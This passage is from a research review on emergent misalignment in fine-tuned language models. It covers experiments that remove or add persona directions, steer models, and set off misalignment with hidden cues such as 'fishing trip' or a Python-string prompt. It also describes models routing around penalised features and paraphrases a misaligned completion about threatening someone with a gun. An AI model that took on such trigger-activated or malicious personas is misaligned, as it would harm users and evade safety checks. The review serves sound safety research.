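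This measurement cannot show whether the model failed to learn the task or lost a broader disposition that included it. Nadaf used the same alignment score for financial answers as for the others, so anything that raises all the scores also reduces the count of bad financial answers. The projection might have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character.

A related experiment makes this last possibility more credible. Nadaf prevented training from changing the weights along eight directions that previously misaligned models had used. This slightly reduced the log-probability margin for misaligned answers, but it also reduced the margin for portraying a capable bad author when asked, from 9.31 to 3.50. Restricting random directions instead left the bad-author margin at 9.56. So far, Nadaf has not found an intervention that greatly improves alignment while preserving the narrow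 behaviour.

### Adding the direction to the untouched model

Nadaf also steered the original model with the strongest of the four directions at each of the same three layers. The strength is the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation at that layer:

| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
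| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Nadaf decided in advance to count only strengths up to 0.30. The drop at 0.50 is not a recovery, since hardly any answers were coherent and 87.4% of those were misaligned. The peak rises from 45.4% to 58.3% if we include answers close to the training subject and average over individual answers rather than groups of prompts.

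The later layers of the original model can therefore already turn this direction into misaligned answers, but not an arbitrary vector of the same length. This does not show that the original model tends to give misaligned answers on its own.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning moves the model as far along this direction as steering does. A steering vector 30% as long as the activation is a large push, and it is applied at three layers. Comparing the two distances would show whether steering and training produce misalignment in a similar way.

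### Removing the subspace after training or from the weights

Projecting out the subspace had less effect on a model that was already misaligned. Nadaf applied the projection while such a model was answering, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf puts the relative reduction at 36.0%, with a confidence interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. Projecting out a random subspace instead gave a rate of 28.2%. The trained model may also express its misalignment through other routes, or removing the subspace at three layers may be too weak once training is over.

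Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, projecting them out of the gradient so that a layer couldn't learn to write along them. This had no noticeable effect on misalignment. With the projection, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, at a rate of 0.819 compared with 0.801 without the projection.

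The difference makes sense if training moves the model along the persona direction indirectly. A layer can change its output in some other direction, and later layers can convert that change into movement along the persona direction. Removing the persona direction from the activations blocks both direct and indirect movement at the chosen layers, while removing it from the weight updates blocks only direct movement.

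Nadaf discusses a result that fits this explanation, from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025). A rank-1 LoRA made a model misaligned, yet the direction it wrote to had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. The changes it caused in later layers reached a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the misalignment direction by layer 40. A developer who looked only for weight changes along the persona direction could therefore miss most of the effect.

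The direct route matters somewhat. When Nadaf kept only the part of each weight update along the persona directions, 11.5% of answers were misaligned and the rate of bad financial advice was 0.507. The weight and activation experiments are also not exactly comparable, because the weight experiments trained only two types of weight matrix and the activation experiments trained seven.

Editing the weights after training did not work either. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reliably reduce misalignment. In another edit, Nadaf projected the subspace out of the weights that write to the residual stream, then steered the edited model with the persona direction. The margin for misaligned answers began to rise at a steering strength of 0.15, the same as without the edit. When Nadaf recomputed the persona directions, about 97% of what they captured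 lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to remove. These edits all used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and a different method might work better.

### Why "necessary to form" does not mean "already there"

Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for the disposition to form, meaning that without the subspace, this model does not become misaligned when trained on these data. This doesn't show that the disposition existed before training.

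The removal experiment would have the same result under unmasking, amplification, and creation that builds on an existing representation. Removing a direction can prevent fine-tuning from producing a persona, but this doesn't show that the model already had that persona.

The model did not become misaligned by a route unrelated to the subspace during two epochs of training. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning can easily create misalignment by another route, but the evidence would be stronger if the model had still learned the task of giving bad financial advice, and it did not.

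Switching the projection off before testing also provides some evidence about masks. If training on bad advice had weakened a safeguard elsewhere in the network even while the persona subspace was removed, the hidden disposition should have appeared once Nadaf switched the projection off and restored the subspace. No misaligned answers appeared, which is evidence against that kind of mask. It is not evidence against a safeguard that acts on the subspace itself, because training creates no pressure to weaken such a safeguard while the subspace is absent.

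Removing the subspace after training stopped about a third of the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers. If the model were merely showing a disposition it had before fine-tuning, and that disposition were located in the subspace, removal should have stopped all of them. Either fine-tuning added something new, or it drew on other parts of the network that the extraction missed.

We also don't know when the subspace formed. Nadaf extracted it from an instruct model, so pretraining could have created it, or training as an assistant could have created or sharpened it. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on the base model the most valuable remaining measurement. All the experiments used one 14-billion-parameter model and LoRA, so the results may not carry over to other models or to full fine-tuning.

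### Transplants and removal in other Qwen models

Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another. The two models shared only their pretraining, so shared fine-tuning could not explain any misalignment in the second. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The 2.83% is an average over three repetitions, each with a direction from a separate training run. The researchers left out a fourth run because it had produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. In the initial experiment, a sentiment direction of the same length gave 0.38%, so adding a meaningful direction does not generally produce the effect. The misaligned answers were spread across all eight test questions.

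The effect is small, less than 2 percentage points above the random level. It is mainly useful as evidence that the second model could already respond to the direction. But the direction came from misaligned models, so the transplant tests a product of fine-tuning rather than a direction the researchers had fixed in advance.

Researchers usually take the direction from a misaligned model. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes computing a difference of means at layer 24 of such a model and projecting it out of every layer, in the same model and in other fine-tuned versions. Soligo (2025) reports that projecting out the misalignment direction re-aligns misaligned models.

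Drake and Eberstadt obtained a partial version of this result. They fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, after which 21.4% of its answers were misaligned. Projecting out the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective group of layers reduced the rate to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left it at about 22%. Projecting the misalignment direction out of all layers reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

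A direction from a model trained on insecure code did not have this effect on the medical model. Nadaf, by contrast, found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had moved in very similar directions (0.90 similarity, compared with 0.11 for random LoRA additions). The three advice datasets resemble one another more than any of them resembles code, which may explain the difference.

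### Steering away from the persona during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from a misalignment direction during training made it more misaligned. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of that direction from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. In one run with a vector half as strong, it rose to 37.8%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, below those of ordinary training.

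They explain this as compensation. Suppose the training answers are most probable when the activations have a projection of 5 onto the misalignment direction v. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce a projection of 5. If researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to produce 9 to reach 5. When the subtraction stops, the projection is 9.

The same arithmetic explains preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed. They add the persona vector during training and stop adding it afterwards. If they add 4 in the example, the weights need to learn only the remaining 1, so the finished model has less of the trait.

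Projecting out v also sets the activation's component along v to zero whatever the weights are, so training cannot lower the loss by moving activations along v. During backpropagation, it replaces the gradient g with g − (g·v)v, so earlier layers receive no gradient along v. Subtracting a constant vector, by contrast, passes g back unchanged.

Nadaf therefore argues that steering away and projecting out are different operations, so their results do not contradict each other. This seems right. Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing a persona direction may backfire on openly harmful data, but their evidence comes from subtracting a vector. Nadaf projected the subspace out during training on openly harmful financial and sports advice, and misalignment did not appear. The model size and training method also differed, so the best check would be to try both operations on the same model with the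 same medical data.

Compensation is a plausible explanation but needs a direct test. If it is correct, the model steered away from the persona during training should end up further along the direction than a normally trained one once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model *towards* the persona while training it on code, which produced no more misalignment than random steering. They conclude that moving a model along the direction during training is not enough to install the behaviour. Compensation would explain this result more simply, because the added vector leaves the weights with less to learn. However, insecure code has little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model anyway.

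These results are easier to explain as amplification than as the release of a fixed disposition. The same data made the model misaligned about a quarter of the time under one procedure and about half the time under another, depending on how much of the shift the weights had to supply. Someone who favours unmasking could reply that ordinary training released only part of the disposition. A persona forecast still has to account for the training procedure as well as the data, because changing the procedure alone doubled the rate of misalignment here.

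### Blocking the direction and ways around the block

Drake and Eberstadt also projected a misalignment direction out during LoRA training on insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction of the same kind. Unlike in Nadaf's experiment, the model kept most of its narrow behaviour, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the random control.

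This is evidence that blocking a direction can reduce broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning. The choice of narrow task may explain the contrast with Nadaf, because giving reckless financial advice is part of being a reckless character, whereas a model can write insecure code without having such a character. The researchers also scored the security of the code separately from the alignment of the other answers. But they blocked only one direction, ran the experiment once and did not eliminate the misalignment.

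The method builds on concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. They fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and compare its activations with those of the original. They then split the difference into candidate directions, using either principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, or a sparse autoencoder. People inspect the candidates and choose those that seem unrelated to the intended task. The researchers then fine-tune the original model with the chosen directions projected out, and test it without the projection.

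According to Drake and Eberstadt, removing the directions a person had chosen reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The human choice matters because, as Nadaf points out, removing the leading principal components without inspecting them also eliminated misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task. The method cannot forecast misalignment before any training, since finding the directions requires a model that is already misaligned. A much simpler remedy, adding 100 harmless examples to the training data, worked equally well.

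Other methods discourage the model from using a direction but don't prevent it. BLOCK-EM, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, adds a penalty to the training loss when selected misalignment features become more active. Nadaf reports that the penalty works at first, but misalignment returns during a second epoch. Ustaomeroglu and Qu attribute this to the model using other features or layers. Runjin Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised changes in the projection onto a persona vector, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

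A penalty on one feature can lead training to use another. Suppose that moving along the penalized feature lowers the task loss by 10 but adds a penalty of 8. The net reduction is only 2, so a different feature that lowers the loss by 3 without a penalty is the better choice. Training may take longer to start using that feature, which would explain why the misalignment returned only in the second epoch. Under a hard projection, training gains nothing from the blocked feature, but it can still use other features that the projection does not cover.

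The bypass weakens the claim that any one set of features is necessary for misalignment. It fits the creation hypothesis, in which a new disposition can form by another route. It fits amplification equally well if that route uses an existing feature the researchers had not selected. To distinguish the two, researchers could compute the replacement directions and test whether steering the original model with them causes misalignment. If it does, the original model could already use those directions.

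Nadaf's projection still worked after two epochs. It may have covered enough of the persona that the model had no other way to learn it, or it may have prevented the model from learning bad advice in any form.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Removing a persona direction reduces misalignment in most of these experiments, but Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report the opposite in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (2026). They mapped language models' representations of personality using profiles from psychology, such as the Big Five and the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), along with traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. The arrangement of these traits changed little after harmful fine-tuning. Removing the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying it reduced misalignment to less than 3%. A second vector, which separates socially good traits from bad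 ones, had the same effects.

The source of the direction and the timing of its removal do not explain the difference:

| Experiment | Source of the direction | When researchers removed it | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Original instruct model | During training | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Nadaf | Original instruct model | After training | Fell from 27.9% to 17.7% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | The misaligned model | After training | Fell from 21.4% to 9.8% |
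| Aneja and colleagues | Original instruct model | After training | Rose above 40% |

A difference in sign convention doesn't fully explain the result either. If the "evil" vector v pointed towards good behaviour, amplifying it would reduce misalignment. But the sign alone can't explain why removing v raised misalignment, because projecting out either v or −v sets the projection to zero. To explain that, we also need to know the projection's value before removal.

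Removing a persona vector sets the model's projection onto it to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose evil answers have an average projection of −1 onto the evil vector and good answers average −5. The vector still points from good to evil, because −1 is greater than −5, but removing it moves the model past the typical evil answer and makes the model more evil. In another model, evil answers might average +5 and good ones +1. Removing the vector would then move the model past the typical good answer and make the model less evil.

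This could also explain the effect of amplification, if amplifying means multiplying the existing component. In the first example, tripling a projection of −3 gives −9, which is further toward the good side. Adding a positive multiple of the evil vector would instead move the model toward evil. Researchers could easily check this explanation by measuring the projections before and after each intervention. They could also avoid the problem by setting the projection to its average in the original model instead of zero.

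A second possibility is that the model uses the "evil" direction to recognise harm as well as to produce it. If the model cannot represent an answer as evil, it may not be able to avoid giving it. Aneja and colleagues favour a similar interpretation and call the directions intrinsic guardrails. OpenAI also distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it, and the strongest protective feature relates to explanatory, instructional text. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning suppresses features related to safety and the assistant's identity. A persona vector averages over many features, so it could include both driving and protective ones, in proportions that depend on the examples used to compute it.

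The traits also differ. Nadaf contrasted reckless writers with careful ones while keeping the text identical, whereas an "evil" vector usually comes from comparing malicious answers with harmless ones that differ in content. Training on bad advice may make a model more careless than malicious. That alone would explain a weak effect from the "evil" vector, but not a strong effect in the opposite direction.

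The zero-point explanation requires the fewest assumptions because it gives the direction no new role. To test it against the guardrail explanation, researchers could compute both kinds of direction from the original version of one misaligned model and apply the same operations to each. If the sign depends only on the starting projection, the results should agree after correcting for that projection.

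If the guardrail explanation is right, removing the protective direction from an instruct model that has had no harmful fine-tuning would remove a mask without teaching the model anything. Coherent, broadly misaligned answers would then be much better evidence for unmasking than any result from blocking a direction during training, provided they did not also appear when researchers removed other directions that the model uses as heavily. Raising misalignment by removing the direction from a model already fine-tuned on harmful data would not be equivalent evidence, because the fine-tuning may have created the tendency that the direction was holding back.

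## Cases where the direction is present but the predicted shift does not follow

A model can contain a working misalignment direction and still not move along it when a developer fine-tunes it on harmful data. The training method, the model and the format of the data all affect the outcome, and their effects can't be determined from the direction alone. Fine-tuning can also change a model's character in ways that no single direction describes.

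### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 6,000 insecure code examples using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, with the same starting weights and prompt format. After LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. All four fully fine-tuned models stayed near zero, and changing the learning rate and the number of epochs never raised misalignment above 1.6% of coherent prose answers.

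The fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code, doing so 3.1% of the time at step 11 and 13.9% at step 67. No checkpoint gave misaligned answers more than 0.75% of the time, so the model doesn't seem to have taken up the persona early and dropped it later.

As described earlier, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model towards the misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning moved it away. A forecast based only on the original model, the direction and the dataset would have been the same for both methods, so it would have been wrong for one of them.

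The rank of the LoRA addition also matters. The results for one training run at each rank were:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Insecure code on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The table lists prose answers separately because models trained at higher ranks often answer ordinary questions with code, which can't count as misaligned prose. Misalignment falls on both measures as rank increases. The rank-32 run gave 5.1%, compared with the 3.4% reported for the main comparison, so small differences between neighbouring ranks may be noise.

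The pattern fits Drake and Eberstadt's view that low-rank LoRA uses the existing persona because it has too little capacity to learn a mechanism specific to the task. At rank 1, the update to each weight matrix can write to only one direction. Higher ranks leave more room to learn a narrow mechanism for inserting security flaws, so training relies less on the persona.

They tested two alternative explanations. The first was that full fine-tuning doesn't move the model toward the persona because it makes larger changes to the weights. When they penalised large changes, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, but misalignment never rose above about 1.1%. The second was that full fine-tuning does move the model toward the persona, but other changes mask the shift. When they kept only the largest components of the weight change, even the single largest one moved the model away from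 the persona, with a cosine of about −0.12.

The LoRA result supports amplification, because the direction was already readable in the base model and training increased its use. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, seems to have created a coding habit rather than a malicious character.

The account fits smaller models poorly. Misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank in both the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, even though a rank-1 addition is at least as restrictive in these models. Drake and Eberstadt answer that using the existing persona helps only if it lowers the training loss, which it did not do in the smallest model.

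Bad medical advice misaligned the model even under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the task itself, which they say brings a model close to broad misalignment. If they are right, LoRA on bad medical advice should also cause misalignment, but they did not measure this. Ed Turner and Anna Soligo, writing about their 2025 work on convergent directions, report 18.8% misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-14B after this training, so the prediction holds in at least one smaller model.

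GPT-4o is harder to explain with this account, which implies that full fine-tuning should produce a narrow solution. Full fine-tuning on insecure code instead makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that GPT-4o represents insecure code as closer to broad misalignment than Qwen2.5-32B does, but they cannot measure this because GPT-4o is a closed model. If the distance can differ between models, the account can fit either outcome unless someone measures the distance before fine-tuning and uses it to make a prediction.

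The shift also depends on which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues report that a model trained only in its later layers can learn the unsafe behaviour in the training domain while showing less of it in other domains. A forecast from a persona direction would therefore need to account for which weights the developer plans to train.

### Differences between models and over the course of training

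Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 LoRA throughout, so their comparison shows how much models differ when the method stays fixed. They trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a description of threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

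Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code. Three other models became misaligned in only one of their two training runs. The size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with parameter count, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. After training on bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation with parameter count was 0.90.

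Larger models may have a more usable representation of a malicious character, or they may learn any new disposition faster, so the correlation with size does not distinguish between amplification and creation. Models that began better aligned also deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), which Schreiber and Goldstein consider consistent with fine-tuning eroding existing alignment. But a model that starts with a high score has further to fall, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

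Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with Gemma-2-27B shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. After training on insecure code, the model wrote it about 21% of the time, roughly twice as often as the comparison model. Yet only 1.7% of its other answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the comparison model, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

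The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint before the insecure-code model became significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, that checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. One DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still safe. GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints are not available, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

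This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that shorter training reduces the spread of a persona mainly by weakening what the model learns in the training domain. They found that the rates inside and outside the domain follow a nearly straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on a normal distribution:

probit(rate outside) = a + b · probit(rate inside)

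The two findings may be compatible, because equal steps on the probit scale are very unequal steps in percentages. Suppose a = −3 and b = 1. When 50% of answers inside the domain are unsafe, only about 0.1% outside it are. At 90% inside, the rate outside is about 4%, and at 99% it is about 25%. Most of the misalignment outside the domain therefore appears as the rate inside goes from 90% to 99%, even though the two rates rise together throughout. A developer who stopped training at 90% would seem to have separated the task from its side effects.

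Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice became misaligned after learning 38.6% of the task on average, and none could retain 90% of the task without misalignment. Early stopping is therefore more promising for insecure code than for data like the medical advice, which resemble the test questions. Neither result shows whether the late shift is a new disposition or increased use of an old representation.

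Internal signs of when a model becomes misaligned have also proved unreliable. Earlier work on a rank-1 LoRA had found that its direction turned sharply around the time misalignment appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* describes training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The sharp turn appeared in the first round but not in the later ones, and across training it did not consistently match the model's behaviour. The good advice was also much longer than the bad, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model's apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared.

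### One direction or several

If different harmful datasets all moved a model along one direction, a developer could monitor that direction alone. Turner and Soligo found evidence for such a shared direction in Qwen2.5-14B. They took a misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice and projected it out of a second model, which was trained on extreme sports advice with a much larger LoRA adapter. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. They infer that fine-tuning works through directions already present in the chat model, and adding such a direction to that model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. This favours the view that fine-tuning amplifies existing directions, but not the stronger claim that the chat model was already disposed to misbehave.

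Li and colleagues note that the directions in this work mostly had cosines above 0.8 with one another. Such figures can mislead because, as mentioned earlier, the uneven spread of activations can make unrelated directions look alike. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction:

h → Σ^(−1/2) h

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first entry by 10 and turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Nearly all of the original similarity came from the first dimension, along which any two texts might differ.

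After whitening, Drake and Eberstadt's directions for insecure code and for medical, financial and sports advice had pairwise cosines of 0.03 to 0.27. Noise cannot explain these low values, because directions for insecure code computed from separate training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. All six pairs of datasets still had higher cosines than an unrelated control, so the directions share a small component.

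Low whitened cosines are consistent with the successful transfer from medical to sports advice. Projecting out a direction removes everything along it in the original, unwhitened space, including the high-variance part that many directions share. To test whether that part explains the transfer, researchers could remove a direction with equally high variance but no connection to misalignment.

Even without whitening, the similarity disappears when the data format changes. Li and colleagues compared a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on odd aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Their misalignment directions had an average cosine of 0.80. When the researchers rewrote the aesthetic preferences as Python functions, the cosine with the medical direction was −0.12. They also took the direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code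 and projected it out of an Olmo model trained on medical advice. Misalignment rose significantly, so relying on a universal misalignment direction could have made that model worse. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment.

Training also does more than move a model along a general direction. In one medical model whose LoRA consisted of nine rank-1 parts, Turner and Soligo found that two parts seemed to contribute to specifically medical misalignment and six to general misalignment. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuned models misbehave less on prompts far from the training data, while models instructed to be evil show no such trend. This counts against the simplest version of amplification, in which training strengthens one malicious character across all prompts.

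The existence of several directions is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning created them, because the original model may already contain them all. Researchers could test this by steering the original model with each direction separately. A direction that had no effect in the original model but controlled the fine-tuned model would be better evidence that training had created something new.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined whether models with similar directions produce them by the same means. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice, then studied 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards the misalignment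 direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, compared with about 0.001 expected if the rankings were random.

They then restored the original outputs of each model's top five heads while it answered questions:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
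| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Replacing the heads' outputs in one model with those from another recovered 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

The overlap is less surprising than the comparison with random rankings suggests, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The test of behaviour used only nine prompts, and none of the models had trained on code. The heads existed before fine-tuning, but they contributed to misalignment through the changes fine-tuning made to their outputs. This is consistent with fine-tuning amplifying an existing disposition, and equally consistent with it creating a new one if the same few heads are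 the easiest place to build it.

### Changes that a single direction cannot describe

A projection onto a persona direction measures how far a model has moved, but not whether the characters it plays have become harder to tell apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested for this in two GPT and two Qwen models. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about moral values ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

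After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme ratings more often. The share of 0s and 5s from GPT-4o rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. By the paper's measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the loss also occurs when the training data is harmless. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

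The researchers looked for a matching internal change in Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the characters differ along:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the main directions. If four directions have equal variances of 1, the ratio is 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character the same distance towards malice would leave the ratio unchanged, so a perfect forecast of that movement could still miss the collapse.

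In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. With one training run per dataset, this is modest evidence of an internal collapse.

The questionnaires give another reason to doubt that a dark character has simply taken over. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the insecure-code models, answering without a role, rated nearly all moral values highly, including those two. This looks more like damage to the models' ability to represent characters than the amplification or creation of a malicious persona, though the same model could have both problems.

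Measuring only the overall rate of misalignment hides a different kind of variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark called EMERGE, which measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Its authors fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

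Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 60% to 72%, for example, gives 0.12/0.40 = 0.30.

The rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions tracked the average of the eight behavioural changes well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it poorly predicted which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the models, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. A forecast that correctly predicted no misalignment on the eight questions would have missed that harm.

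Susceptibility varied greatly, from an average change of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may come from its architecture. In 48 of its 64 layers, a different mechanism replaces attention, and LoRA did not modify that mechanism. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size in the benchmark, but the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, well below the level at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code.

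EMERGE measures behaviour, not activations, so it can't show whether fine-tuning amplified existing directions or created new ones. Persona researchers could still use it as a harder test by computing a direction for each of the eight behaviours and checking whether the projections predict the full set of changes.

### Misalignment that appears only with a trigger

Some fine-tuned models seem well behaved until a prompt resembles their training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

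The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. A model trained only on insecure code improved after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, several times more often than without it.

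Triggers also complicate a common remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt presented insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, misalignment after LoRA training fell from 4.75% to zero on the eight usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The method worked when the model was tested without a system prompt, but misaligned answers returned under harmless instructions, such as one telling the model to be truth-seeking. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

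Dubiński and colleagues interpret such results as "conditional personas", which the model adopts only when certain cues are present. Fine-tuning probably created the cue's effect, because the original models did not respond to the cue with misaligned answers. The representation of the persona may still predate fine-tuning, so the experiments are compatible with fine-tuning having both amplified an existing persona and created the link between it and the cue.

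Even an accurate persona direction might not reveal a change that appears only on prompts containing a particular cue. Suppose fine-tuning raises the projection by 20 units on prompts with the cue and not at all on others. If 1 in 100 test prompts contains the cue, the average rise is only 0.2 units, which could easily be mistaken for noise. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure the projection and score the model's behaviour separately on prompts that resemble the training data.
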